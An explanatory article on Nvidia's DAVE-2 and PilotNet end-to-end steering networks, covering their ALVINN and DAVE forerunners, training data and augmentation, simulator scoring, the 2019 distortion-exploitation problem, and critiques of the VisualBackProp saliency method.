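# Nvidia's DAVE-2 and PilotNet: learning to steer a car from camera images

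## What DAVE-2 was and where it came from

DAVE-2 was an experimental self-driving system that researchers at the chip company Nvidia described in April 2016. It steered a car on public roads in New Jersey with a single neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The network turned pictures of the road from one front-facing camera into steering commands, 30 times a second. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) expresses each command as 1/r, where r is the desired turning radius in metres. Zero means straight ahead, negative values mean left and positive values mean right. Nvidia later renamed the project PilotNet and developed it until at least 2020.

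DAVE-2 controlled only the steering. The car's ordinary adaptive cruise control set the speed, according to replies to readers of NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, a blog version of the paper. The network based each steering decision on the current camera image alone. The system could not plan a route or start a turn at an intersection, so a human driver did both and stayed ready to take the wheel at any other time.

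### How a picture becomes a steering command

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. In a fully connected network, each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, with a separate weight for each connection. For images this requires a very large number of weights, and a network with too many weights for its training data may memorise the examples.

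A convolutional neural network (CNN) avoids much of this by reusing the same weights across the image. It slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and records how strongly each spot matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid of responses is a feature map. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the final report on a forerunner of DAVE-2, gives the example of a 3-by-3 filter, which fits into a 14-by-14-pixel image at 144 positions. This makes 1,296 connections but only nine weights to learn. Later layers slide their own filters over earlier feature maps and so respond to combinations of patterns. DAVE-2's network had about 27 million connections and only 250,000 adjustable numbers.

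Nobody designs the filters. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The computer feeds the network a picture, compares its output with the desired output and calculates a cost C, which for DAVE-2 was the squared difference between the two steering commands, averaged over the examples. Backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how much C would change if each weight w changed slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

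w ← w − η · ∂C/∂w

Here η is the step size. The computer repeats this step over all the examples until the loss stops falling. The engineers then test the network on pictures not used in training.

In the basic case, DAVE-2's desired output was the human driver's steering at the moment the camera took the picture. Training a system to copy recorded human actions is called behavioural cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists the steps: collect demonstrations from an expert, choose a form for the model, choose a measure of the gap between the model's actions and the expert's, and train the model. The engineer doesn't have to define good driving, and the car doesn't have to learn by trial and error in traffic.

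The textbook also names the main obstacle, covariate shift. The training examples cover only the situations that the human driver got into. When the network steers, its small errors can carry the car into situations missing from the recordings, where its output is less reliable and the next error may be larger. For example, a careful driver who keeps to the middle of the lane leaves almost no record of how to get back there from the edge. Nvidia addressed this by adding altered images, with corrected steering, to the training data.

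### Two designs on one stretch of road

DAVE-2 is an example of end-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a steering command or a path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the established alternative, modular driving, as a chain of separately engineered stages. Perception finds the drivable area and the other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

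*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes photographs of a highway bridge near Nvidia's office in Holmdel, New Jersey, taken at two points about 50 metres apart. The road is easy to read at one point but has been patched repeatedly at the other. On the easy part, a modular system's perception stage locates the lane markings and passes their positions to the planner, which sets a path midway between them for the controller to follow. On the patched part, the seams may look like markings or hide the real ones. If the perception stage then puts a lane boundary in the wrong place, the planner can't detect the error because it receives only the positions, not the image.

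DAVE-2 takes in a whole camera image and outputs a single steering value. No part of the network is specifically assigned to find lane markings. If guard rails or the general shape of the road correlated with how human drivers steered in the training data, the network can use those cues where lane markings don't help.

Bojarski and colleagues wrote that hand-written rules would do a passable job on the easy part of the road and would "probably fail" on the patched part. They had a stake in the answer, and their judgement bears more on hand-written rules than on modular driving in general. Nebot and Berrio Perez note that each module may itself use machine learning, and a lane detector trained on thousands of patched roads would be harder for DAVE-2 to outperform. A modular system still has the drawback that later stages cannot use anything the perception stage leaves out of its output. In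 exchange, an engineer can inspect that output, see that the lane boundary was wrong, and repair or replace the faulty stage. DAVE-2 has no such intermediate output to inspect, and the later dispute over its opacity stems from this.

The term "end-to-end" has since broadened. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it overloaded, since many current systems called end-to-end keep internal maps of lanes and objects and train them together for the final driving task. Systems like DAVE-2, which turn camera images into steering commands, fit the narrowest meaning of the term.

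### ALVINN

The idea was 27 years old by then. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. His paper *ALVINN* describes a tiny, fully connected network with 1,217 inputs. Of these, 960 came from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 came from a laser range finder, and the last indicated whether the road in the previous image was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The inputs fed a middle, "hidden" layer of 29 units, which fed 46 outputs. Forty-five of the outputs stood for directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the strongest response.

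Surveys such as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) trace behavioural cloning to Pomerleau's 1989 work, though his network had not yet learned from a driver. He trained it on 1,200 artificial road images, for which a program could calculate the correct direction. It then drove a van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of his university's campus, in sunny autumn weather. A conventional image-processing program from the same university drove the course about as accurately at twice the speed, though on a faster computer.

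Once the generator of artificial roads existed, half an hour of training gave results that had taken the university's vision groups many months of programming and tuning. Pomerleau's explanation was that "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features", and the hidden units support this. After training on roads of one width, they typically responded to whole roads in particular positions, but when the width varied, a typical unit responded only to the left edge of the road.

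Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version, which introduced learning from a driver. This network had only five hidden units and no range finder. A person drove the van at about four miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on the live camera image and the driver's current steering. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates a recovery, so Pomerleau had the software make 14 sideways-shifted copies of each image, with the steering corrected to match. Nvidia's method of altering training images derives from this technique.

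ALVINN then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, on roads that included a dirt track, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, using a separately trained network for each. A hand-coded system in Germany was already reaching 60 miles per hour on the autobahn by following features its programmers had chosen, such as painted lines. Pomerleau argued that learning made it easier to adapt to new kinds of road, because it took only a few minutes of driving instead of new feature detectors and a new steering algorithm.

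### DAVE and the LAGR programme

DAVE-2 is named after DAVE, the DARPA Autonomous Vehicle. In 2003 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for a short project to find out whether a robot could learn the entire loop from sensors to steering. Larry Jackel managed it for DARPA. The researchers included several of his former colleagues from Bell Labs and AT&T: Urs Muller, Beat Flepp, Eric Cosatto and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks. Their vehicle was a radio-controlled truck about 50 centimetres long with two cameras. It sent video to a nearby computer, which ran the network and radioed steering commands back. The hardware cost about $30,000.

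In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, LeCun, Muller and colleagues describe how an operator in video goggles gathered the examples by driving the truck straight ahead until an obstacle came close, then steering around it. The operator drove in parks, backyards and construction sites on 17 days. The team used about 95,000 pairs of images for training and 32,000 for testing. The network was a six-layer CNN with about 72,000 adjustable numbers.

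DAVE steered using images from one moment at a time. LeCun and colleagues avoided sequences of frames because people steer smoothly, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering angle well, and a sequence reveals that rate. A network trained on sequences would have learned to continue whatever turn the truck was making, and the truck would have gone in circles when driving on its own. DAVE-2 also used single frames.

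The project also produced early evidence that one camera might be enough. When Net-Scale Technologies, Muller's company, trained the network with the same camera's image in both inputs, its choice of left, straight or right matched the operator's on 62.8% of test images, compared with 64.2% with two cameras. The engineers could still set up indoor scenes in which only the two-camera network avoided the obstacle.

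DAVE's 64% match with the operator understates its performance, since a truck can often pass an obstacle on either side and the operator chose only one. However, in complex surroundings DAVE averaged only about 20 metres between crashes, or some ten seconds at its typical speed of two metres per second. It also tended to drive towards the sun when the sun was low. According to the 2016 paper, DAVE was too unreliable to replace modular approaches off-road.

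DARPA nevertheless used the result to justify a much larger programme, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), which began in December 2004 according to LeCun's project page at NYU. Eight teams received $2 million to $3 million each, as Scientific American's *No Directions Required* reported when the programme ended, and the best software drove 2.5 times as fast as the software that came with the robots. LeCun and Muller's joint entry ran a quick search for nearby obstacles alongside a slower analysis of distant terrain, whereas DAVE had used a single network.

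### The project at Nvidia

Muller and Flepp joined Nvidia in February 2015 and formed the core of a new group in Holmdel. Jackel co-authored the 2016 paper. By then researchers had far larger collections of labelled images than in 2004 and had learned to train CNNs on graphics processors, the chips Nvidia sells.

The group knew that success on public roads was far from certain. In the 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues list the questions that were open at the start:

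- Can an end-to-end approach scale to production?
- Does video of the road, paired with human steering commands, contain enough information to learn to steer?
- Can an end-to-end network outperform more traditional approaches?

In the first experiment, the group fixed three GoPro cameras to the hood of a car with suction cups, at the left, centre and right, and trained a network to tell which camera had taken a given picture. It succeeded, which showed that the pictures contained usable information about the car's sideways position. A year later, in February 2016, the group received its first car that a computer could steer, a modified Lincoln MKZ, and within weeks it was on public roads.

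The April 2016 paper mainly shows that camera images contain enough information for lane following. It doesn't compare DAVE-2 with a modular system, so its claim that end-to-end learning is the better method rests on argument and prediction. Bojarski and colleagues wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. They reasoned that engineers pick intermediate goals such as lane detection because people can interpret them, and that this "doesn't automatically guarantee maximum system performance". A lane detector can score better on its own test without the car driving any better. If training adjusts all the processing at once to improve the final output, the internal parts can take whatever form works best for that purpose. They also expected the networks to be smaller, since the system would learn to do the job in as few processing steps as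 possible.

Nothing ensures that the stages people find easy to understand are the best ones for driving, but it does not follow that a single network will do better. That depends on the data and on whether the error minimised in training is a good measure of driving. DAVE-2 was trained to minimise the difference between its steering command and the desired one for each image. People chose that measure too, partly because it was easy to record. Results from DAVE had already shown that such a score can be a poor guide to how well a vehicle actually drives, so the Nvidia group needed other ways to evaluate its network's driving.

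## Training the network and testing it on the road

### Recording and choosing the examples

By 28 March 2016, Nvidia's drivers had recorded about 72 hours of driving, mostly in central New Jersey, with some highway driving in four other states. Bojarski and colleagues report in their 2016 paper that the drives covered roads with and without lane markings, residential streets with parked cars, tunnels and unpaved roads, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow, both day and night. The group asked the drivers to pay full attention but otherwise drive as they usually did.

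Three cameras behind the windshield filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. The left and right cameras showed the road as it would look from a car further to one side, and Nvidia used them only for training.

The label for each picture, meaning the output the network should produce, was 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. Using 1/r avoids the problem that r is infinite on a straight road. For example, when a car goes from a very gentle right curve into a very gentle left one, r might go from 10,000 metres through infinity to minus 10,000, while 1/r goes only from 0.0001 through zero to minus 0.0001. The turning radius also doesn't depend on the car's geometry, whereas the steering-wheel angle needed for a given curve does.

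The group kept only footage in which the driver stayed in a lane, and discarded lane changes and turns. It sampled this footage at 10 frames per second, because frames closer together are nearly identical. At that rate, even the full 72 hours of driving would yield only about 2.6 million frames per camera. Most ordinary driving is nearly straight, which biases a network towards driving straight, so the group raised the share of frames that showed curves.

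The paper doesn't report how much this helped, but Toromanoff, Wirbel and colleagues (2018) at the car-parts maker Valeo measured the effect on their own similar network in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera*. They used more than 200 hours of driving from the Paris region, in which over 90% of steering-wheel angles were within 10 degrees of straight ahead. They scored their networks by the share of time each could drive without help in a simulator. Removing about 85% of the straight frames raised the score on sharp turns from 73.7% to 87.5% but lowered it on highways and country roads from 98.7% to 97.2%. When they also repeated the sharp-turn frames, the highway score dropped to 91.8%.

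### Teaching the network to recover

Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's 1/r and the label. This measure treats each picture separately, but on the road each steering command affects the next picture. On a straight road, an error of 0.001 would steer the car along a curve with a radius of one kilometre. The squared error is a millionth, but if the error persists, the car will be a metre off its line after 45 metres, in less than two seconds at highway speed. Errors of the same size that alternated between left and right would have the same mean squared error but would largely cancel out.

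Careful drivers rarely drift far from the centre of the lane, so the group added pictures that showed the car off-centre or turned. The side cameras captured two of the shifts directly. Software produced the other shifts and all the rotations by viewpoint transformation, which redraws a picture as if the camera had moved.

Redrawing the picture exactly would require knowing the distance to everything in it. The software instead assumed that everything below the horizon lay on flat ground and everything above it was infinitely far away. This works for the road surface but distorts anything that stands on it, such as cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training", but the group had to revise that judgement in 2019.

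The software drew the size of each shift and rotation from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and twice the spread measured in human drivers. In the 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues put the typical spread of drivers around the lane centre at 20 centimetres, which would make the spread of the shifts about 40 centimetres. Toromanoff and colleagues chose 45 centimetres for shifts and 5 degrees for rotations.

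The new label was the steering that would return the car to the desired position and direction in two seconds. The 2016 paper gives no formula for it, but Toromanoff and colleagues published theirs:

new steering = driver's steering + Kₑ · Δe + K_θ · Δθ

Δe is the artificial shift, Δθ is the artificial rotation, and the two K values set how strongly to correct each. Kₑ falls as speed rises because a faster car needs less steering to move sideways by the same amount in the same time.

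The network needed rotated training pictures as well as shifted ones. Before Nvidia had a car that a computer could steer, it tested a network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a bicycle path near the office. The robot drove a few tens of metres and then drifted off the path. The engineers suspected that the network could correct a sideways shift but not a wrong heading. A vehicle in the middle of a path but pointing three degrees to one side moves a metre sideways every 19 metres, and pictures taken from shifted but correctly aligned positions contain no example of how to respond. The engineers added rotated pictures, which they made by moving all the pixels left or right by the same amount, and the Husky then stayed on the path.

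### The network layer by layer

The network's input is a picture 66 pixels high and 200 wide, split into one plane for brightness and two for colour. A fixed first step rescales the pixel values, and five convolutional layers follow. The first three move their filters two pixels at a time, so each roughly halves the height and width of the feature maps. The last two move their filters one pixel at a time. The fifth layer outputs 64 maps of 1 by 18, or 1,152 numbers, which the fully connected layers reduce to a single value of 1/r.

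Each filter has one weight per pixel it covers in each incoming map, plus one adjustable offset. This is enough to count the whole network:

| Layer | Filters or units | Output (height × width × maps) | Weights + offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 24 filters, 5×5 | 31 × 98 × 24 | 5·5·3·24 + 24 = 1,824 |
| Convolution 2 | 36 filters, 5×5 | 14 × 47 × 36 | 5·5·24·36 + 36 = 21,636 |
| Convolution 3 | 48 filters, 5×5 | 5 × 22 × 48 | 5·5·36·48 + 48 = 43,248 |
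| Convolution 4 | 64 filters, 3×3 | 3 × 20 × 64 | 3·3·48·64 + 64 = 27,712 |
| Convolution 5 | 64 filters, 3×3 | 1 × 18 × 64 | 3·3·64·64 + 64 = 36,928 |
| Fully connected 1 | 100 units | 100 | 1,152·100 + 100 = 115,300 |
| Fully connected 2 | 50 units | 50 | 100·50 + 50 = 5,050 |
| Fully connected 3 | 10 units | 10 | 50·10 + 10 = 510 |
| Output | 1 unit | 1 | 10·1 + 1 = 11 |
| **Total** | | | **252,219** |

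The total agrees with the paper's 250,000 and with the 252,200 that *DeepPicarMicro* (Bechtel, Weng and Yun, 2022) lists for the same design. Most of the 27 million connections come from reusing the same weights at many positions. For instance, the second convolutional layer applies its 21,600 weights at 658 positions, which makes 14.2 million connections.

Some copies of Nvidia's network are much larger than the original. In *DeepPicar* (2017), Bechtel, McEllhiney and colleagues removed an extra layer with about 1.3 million adjustable numbers that they found in the open-source version they started from. The Valeo network has a layer of the same size, which makes it about six times as large as the original. Without the extra layer, the network is small enough that Bechtel and colleagues ran it about 40 times a second on a $35 Raspberry Pi computer.

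### The simulator and the autonomy score

A useful test of a driving network has to let the network's own mistakes build up. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in an open-source driving simulator, calls low error on unseen recordings necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability. Toromanoff and colleagues doubt that such error is even a valid way to compare networks, because a network trained without shifted pictures can have a lower error than the same network trained with them, and then fail to drive a real car.

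Nvidia's simulator did this with recorded video. The group first marked the lane centre for each frame by hand. The software redrew the first frame as if the car were at the lane centre and fed it to the network. A mathematical model then calculated where the network's steering command would take the car. The software redrew the next frame from the new position, and the cycle repeated. Whenever the simulated car was more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back.

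That limit was generous, because in a standard 12-foot American highway lane, a car as wide as the group's Lincoln already has its outer wheels slightly over the line when it reaches the limit.

The test routes covered about 100 miles and three hours. The group assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, enough for a person to take the wheel, re-centre the car and switch the system back on. It then calculated:

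autonomy = (1 − (number of interventions × 6 seconds) / elapsed time in seconds) × 100

With 10 interventions of six seconds each in 600 seconds, people would be steering for 60 seconds, so autonomy is 90%, with one intervention a minute. The average time between interventions is six seconds divided by the share of time not driven autonomously, so a score of 99% means one every ten minutes.

The score separates good networks from useless ones. Using the same formula and one-metre limit, Toromanoff and colleagues found that a simulated car that only went straight scored 8% in town and 14% on highways and country roads. Their best networks scored above 99% in town. But when they first put a network in a real car, it drove worse than in simulation because the car's camera was calibrated differently from the one used for training.

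### Road results in 2016 and 2017

Nvidia road-tested only networks that had done well in the simulator. On a typical drive from Holmdel to nearby Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a multi-lane highway, without an intervention.

Driving without a takeover for 98% of the time on the local drive could mean one six-second takeover every five minutes or one 30-second takeover every 25 minutes. The paper doesn't report how many takeovers there were or what would have happened without them. At either rate, a passenger could not safely have stopped watching the road.

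The highway run was too short to establish much. According to the 2020 history, early versions averaged about 10 kilometres between failures in the centre lane of the same parkway. If failures occur at random at that rate, a car will complete 10 miles without a failure about one time in five. A year after the first road tests, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) called the initial results encouraging but said the system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention.

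The network also drove worse when conditions differed from those in its training recordings. For the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in January 2017, the group trained it on recordings of the closed demonstration course made during an unusually rainy spell just before Christmas. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after workers changed the fencing and banners around the course. The engineers retrained the network on site with pictures of the new lighting and surroundings. By their account, the Lincoln and an Audi SUV then drove well throughout the show, carrying hundreds of passengers.

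The incident suggests that the network had come to depend on details of the course unrelated to the lane's position. Because training was quick, this dependence was easy both to introduce and to repair. Audi of America's president claimed that the Audi had learned the course in only four days, according to CTA, which organises the show.

### From a steering value to a path

Outputting a single steering value was another weakness, because the path a car takes for a given command also depends on its dynamics, the road surface and the sideways slope of the road. The value alone isn't enough to predict where the car will be a few seconds later, and it is hard to combine with a separate system that detects obstacles.

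Later versions of PilotNet output a path of 100 points, spaced a metre apart, and a separate controller steered the car along it. By 2020 the network produced seven such paths: one for staying in the lane, four for the first and second halves of lane changes to the left and right, and two for taking the left or right branch where the road splits. An external navigation system chose among them.

The network and its training data also grew. From 2017, a fleet of Ford cars recorded driving data in the United States, Japan and Europe. Training on millions of frames took about two weeks. In the 2020 network, a single layer connecting 10,240 numbers to 256 units has 2.6 million weights, ten times as many as all of DAVE-2.

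At first the training target was the path that the human driver had taken. Because of a failure in 2019, the group replaced it with the centre of the lane, calculated from lane edges that people marked in the recordings. DAVE-2's designers had wanted to avoid singling out human-chosen features such as lane markings, but this change brought human judgement of the lane's position back into training.

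### The networks that scored better and drove worse

The group tested PilotNet in the Augmented Resimulator, which worked like the 2016 simulator. For years the Resimulator's results had matched the car's performance on the road. In mid-2019, after the engineers added training data and adjusted the network and the sampling, the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the real car became less stable.

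The simulator tests accidentally included some recordings of lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in a lane performed them perfectly. The networks were following the path of the person who had driven the recording car. Nothing on the road called for a lane change, so the redrawn pictures must have contained information about that path.

The simulated picture has little distortion when the simulated car is where the recording car was. The further apart the two are, the more the poles and other cars lean. The group had used the same transformation to make its training pictures, with labels that directed the car back to the human driver's path. The lean of a lamppost therefore indicated the correct output as reliably as the road did. A network that used this cue stayed close to the human driver's path in the simulator and scored well, but it drove poorly on a real road, where the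 distortions were absent.

Bojarski and colleagues called this "cheating" and named the effect "model affinity to perturbation artifacts", or MAPA. It appeared even in artificial images of a perfectly flat world, with no upright objects to distort, so networks could also use pixel-level traces that people can't see. The engineers had contributed to the effect by keeping whatever changes raised the simulator score, which also favoured networks that exploited the distortions.

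To measure the effect, a person drove the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, first near the left edge of a lane and then near the right edge. The group ran the network in the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, while one that relies on distortions will move towards the human driver's side. The score is:

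MAPA = ½ · | (y_L − ȳ) / h_L + (y_R − ȳ) / h_R | × 100%

Here y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, ȳ is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human driver's average distances. Distances are positive to the left and negative to the right.

In the report's example, the human drives one metre left of centre and then one metre right, and the network drives half a metre left and then half a metre right. The mean ȳ is zero, so the score is ½ · (0.5 + 0.5) × 100%, or 50%. A network that copied the human exactly would score 100%. One that stayed 30 centimetres left of centre both times would score zero, because subtracting ȳ removes any constant bias. So a network with a low score isn't following the distortions, but it may still drive badly.

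Networks trained on human paths often scored above 50%. The group fixed this by training on the marked lane centres instead. Because human drivers wander around the centre, a given distortion then no longer corresponded to one correct answer. The distortion still gave a rough hint, but the network could locate the centre exactly only from the road. Scores fell below 5%, and the group reported excellent driving on the road but gave no figures for it.

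The problem can also occur without Nvidia's flat-ground assumption. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes it at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. The company's software estimated the distance to each part of the scene before redrawing it, but its driving networks still exploited the remaining errors. The Valeo scores deserve some caution because that team also trained and tested with the same transformation and used the human path as the target.

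### From 10 to 500 kilometres

By mid-2020 the group's main measure was mean distance between failures (MDBF), the distance driven divided by the number of failures. The simulator now counted a failure as soon as any wheel touched a lane boundary. Bojarski and colleagues put highway MDBF at about 500 kilometres, up from about 10 for the early versions. Part of the gain came from keeping more detail in the distant part of the picture, which raised simulated MDBF by about 50% and stopped the car from swerving before exits.

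The figure covers only divided highways and excludes the places where they split or merge. The chart of MDBF over time in the 2020 history shows results from the simulator, not the road. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System* says the result isn't directly comparable with most other published figures, because PilotNet used one camera and no maps, radar or lidar (laser range-finding). NVIDIA presented PilotNet as one layer of a larger system.

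The best road evidence is a trip from Holmdel to North Carolina and back, about 1,300 kilometres, with stretches of heavy rain and night driving. The car needed one highway intervention. That is a large advance on 2016 and is consistent with an average of 500 kilometres between interventions. If interventions occur at random, however, it is also statistically compatible with a true average as low as about 230 kilometres.

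## Finding out what the network looks at

In 1991 ALVINN was steering a Humvee when the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved to one side. Pomerleau avoided a crash only by grabbing the wheel. He found the cause by testing the network's responses to a wide range of images, according to Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, which relies on his recollection 25 years later. The network had used the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, and the appearance of the bridge disrupted its steering.

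The grass had worked well enough on ordinary roads that no one could see the problem from the driving. Testing responses one image at a time did reveal it, but this is slow and depends on the engineer thinking of the right images to try. Nvidia's researchers wanted to see which parts of any given image influenced the steering.

### The first pictures from inside DAVE-2

In the 2016 paper on DAVE-2, Bojarski and colleagues showed the feature maps of the network's first two layers for two camera images. The maps clearly showed the outline of the road in the image of an unpaved road, but contained mostly noise for the image of a forest with no road. The group concluded that the network had learned to detect useful road features from human steering alone, without being trained to find the outlines of roads.

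Two pictures are weak evidence for this. A filter with random weights also tends to respond differently at the boundary between dirt and grass than on either side of it, so an untrained network might have produced a visible outline too. The paper doesn't compare the trained network with an untrained one. The first two layers are also the furthest from the output, and a response there may have no effect on the steering. The group listed better visualisation among its future work.

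### How VisualBackProp works

Later that year the group published a method that combines the feature maps of all the convolutional layers into one saliency map, a picture meant to mark the parts of an image that matter most to the network's output. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, start from the idea that deeper layers contain less and less information that is irrelevant to the output. Their maps are coarse, however: in DAVE-2's fifth convolutional layer, each map is only one row of 18 values. Early layers have fine detail but respond to many things that don't matter for steering. VisualBackProp uses the deep maps to filter the early ones:

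1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map in the layer below. Each value spreads over the area that its filter covered, and overlapping values add up.
3. Multiply the two maps, position by position.
4. Enlarge the result, multiply it by the next map down, and continue until the result is the size of the camera image.
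5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

In a small example, an early layer has four positions in a row, and a deeper layer has two, each covering two of the early ones. A lane line appears at position 2 and a shadow at position 4.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 (lane line) | Position 3 | Position 4 (shadow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer, averaged | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Deeper layer, enlarged | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
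| Product | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shadow caused the strongest response in the earlier layer, but it disappears from the result because the deeper layer's output there is zero. In a real network, an averaged map is zero only where every filter's response is zero, so irrelevant detail will often only fade.

The method is fast because it needs only values that the network has already computed to steer. On a laptop graphics chip it took 2.0 milliseconds per image on average. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that passes the output backwards and divides it among the units that contributed to it, took 24.6 milliseconds. At 30 images a second, there are about 33 milliseconds for each image. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues timed both methods on networks trained on public driving data from the online school Udacity, not on PilotNet, and found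 the maps very similar.

### What the maps highlighted

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied the method to PilotNet to find ways to improve the system and to build trust that it was using the right cues. On a marked road, the maps highlighted the lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal crosswalk line. On a street without markings they highlighted the parked cars, and on another road the grass at the edge. They also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, a kind that had never appeared in the training data as far as the group knew. In the 2020 history, Bojarski and colleagues show a similar case, where the map marked a Bobcat front loader on one side of the road and the curb on the other. A monitor in the test car displayed the maps during driving.

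The 2017 paper concludes that PilotNet had learned to recognise subtle features such as roadside bushes and "atypical vehicle classes". The maps support only the weaker claim that the network responded to something at those places. A construction vehicle at the roadside has strong edges where it meets the road, and a network that used only those edges could produce the same map.

The highlighted grass is similarly ambiguous. The 2017 paper presents it as a cue that human drivers would use too, but ALVINN had also followed grass, and that caused the swerve at the bridge. The map doesn't show whether the network uses grass as one cue among several or fails without it.

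### The pixel-shift test

The group also used 200 images to test whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering. In each image, they selected every pixel where the saliency map was above a threshold, widened the selected regions by 30 pixels and treated the rest as background. In separate tests, they then shifted only the regions, only the background, and the whole image sideways. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in the network's output, 1/r.

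Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and almost as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues were therefore confident that their method finds the regions most important for steering.

The 30-pixel widening weakens this conclusion. The group chose this width by experiment, to allow for the large area of the image that affects each value in a deep layer. PilotNet's input was 66 pixels high and 200 wide. If the group widened the regions in every direction at this resolution, a single highlighted pixel became a block up to 61 pixels square, and four such blocks side by side could cover nearly the whole picture. Shifting the highlighted regions would then be almost the same as shifting the whole picture. The paper doesn't report how much of the picture the regions covered,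 or any test that shifted randomly chosen regions of the same size.

Moving one part of a picture over another also leaves breaks in lane lines and road edges that a camera would never record, and the network may not respond to such images as it does to real ones. This is a smaller problem, because shifting the background creates the same breaks and had little effect. The use of medians matters more for safety. If the background controlled the steering in 10 of the 200 images, the median would barely change, yet those 10 could be the ones in which the car leaves its lane.

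Despite these reservations, the test is reasonable evidence that PilotNet usually steered by things in or near the highlighted regions. It can't show which object in a region mattered, or how the network used it.

### What the maps leave out

VisualBackProp uses only the convolutional layers. Kobayashi and Enomoto (2021), in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset*, point out that it ignores the fully connected layers, which turn the detected features into a steering command. In DAVE-2, these layers contain about 121,000 of the 252,000 adjustable numbers. Reversing the signs of the 11 numbers in the output layer would make the car steer left wherever it had steered right, but it would not change the saliency map.

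The method also leaves out the weights between the convolutional layers. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues define the true contribution of a pixel X as

φ(X) = γ(X) · Σ Π [a / (a + b)] · w

and prove that VisualBackProp calculates

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ Π a

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value and c is a constant. The sum runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product runs over the connections along each path. For each connection, w is the weight, a is the activation (output) of the unit it leads to, and b is that unit's offset. Because the second formula has no w, a feature can brighten the map even if the next layer multiplies it by nearly zero.

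The paper argues that the difference is small in practice because small filters create few paths. But by its own count, a unit in DAVE-2's third layer can feed 3 · 3 · 64 = 576 units in the fourth. And even if there were few paths, their weights could still differ.

While training an electric wheelchair to drive itself, Kobayashi and Enomoto found that a few very large activations could dominate the multiplication and blur the map across the whole image. They rescaled each layer's map before multiplying, and extended the method back through the fully connected layers by following the largest 10% of the weights. Their revised maps highlighted a stop sign where the wheelchair had learned to stop.

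### Later tests of saliency methods

A plausible-looking saliency map may have little to do with what a network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM didn't change, however much of the network the researchers randomised. Simple gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, passed the test, as did Grad-CAM. Some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

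VisualBackProp would fail the first stages of this test on DAVE-2, because they randomise the fully connected layers, which its maps don't depend on. The maps do depend on the convolutional weights, however. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues published maps of one image at successive stages of training, in which the lane markings gradually emerge. The method's similarity to layer-wise relevance propagation is less reassuring, because *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks of a network's weights had been randomised.

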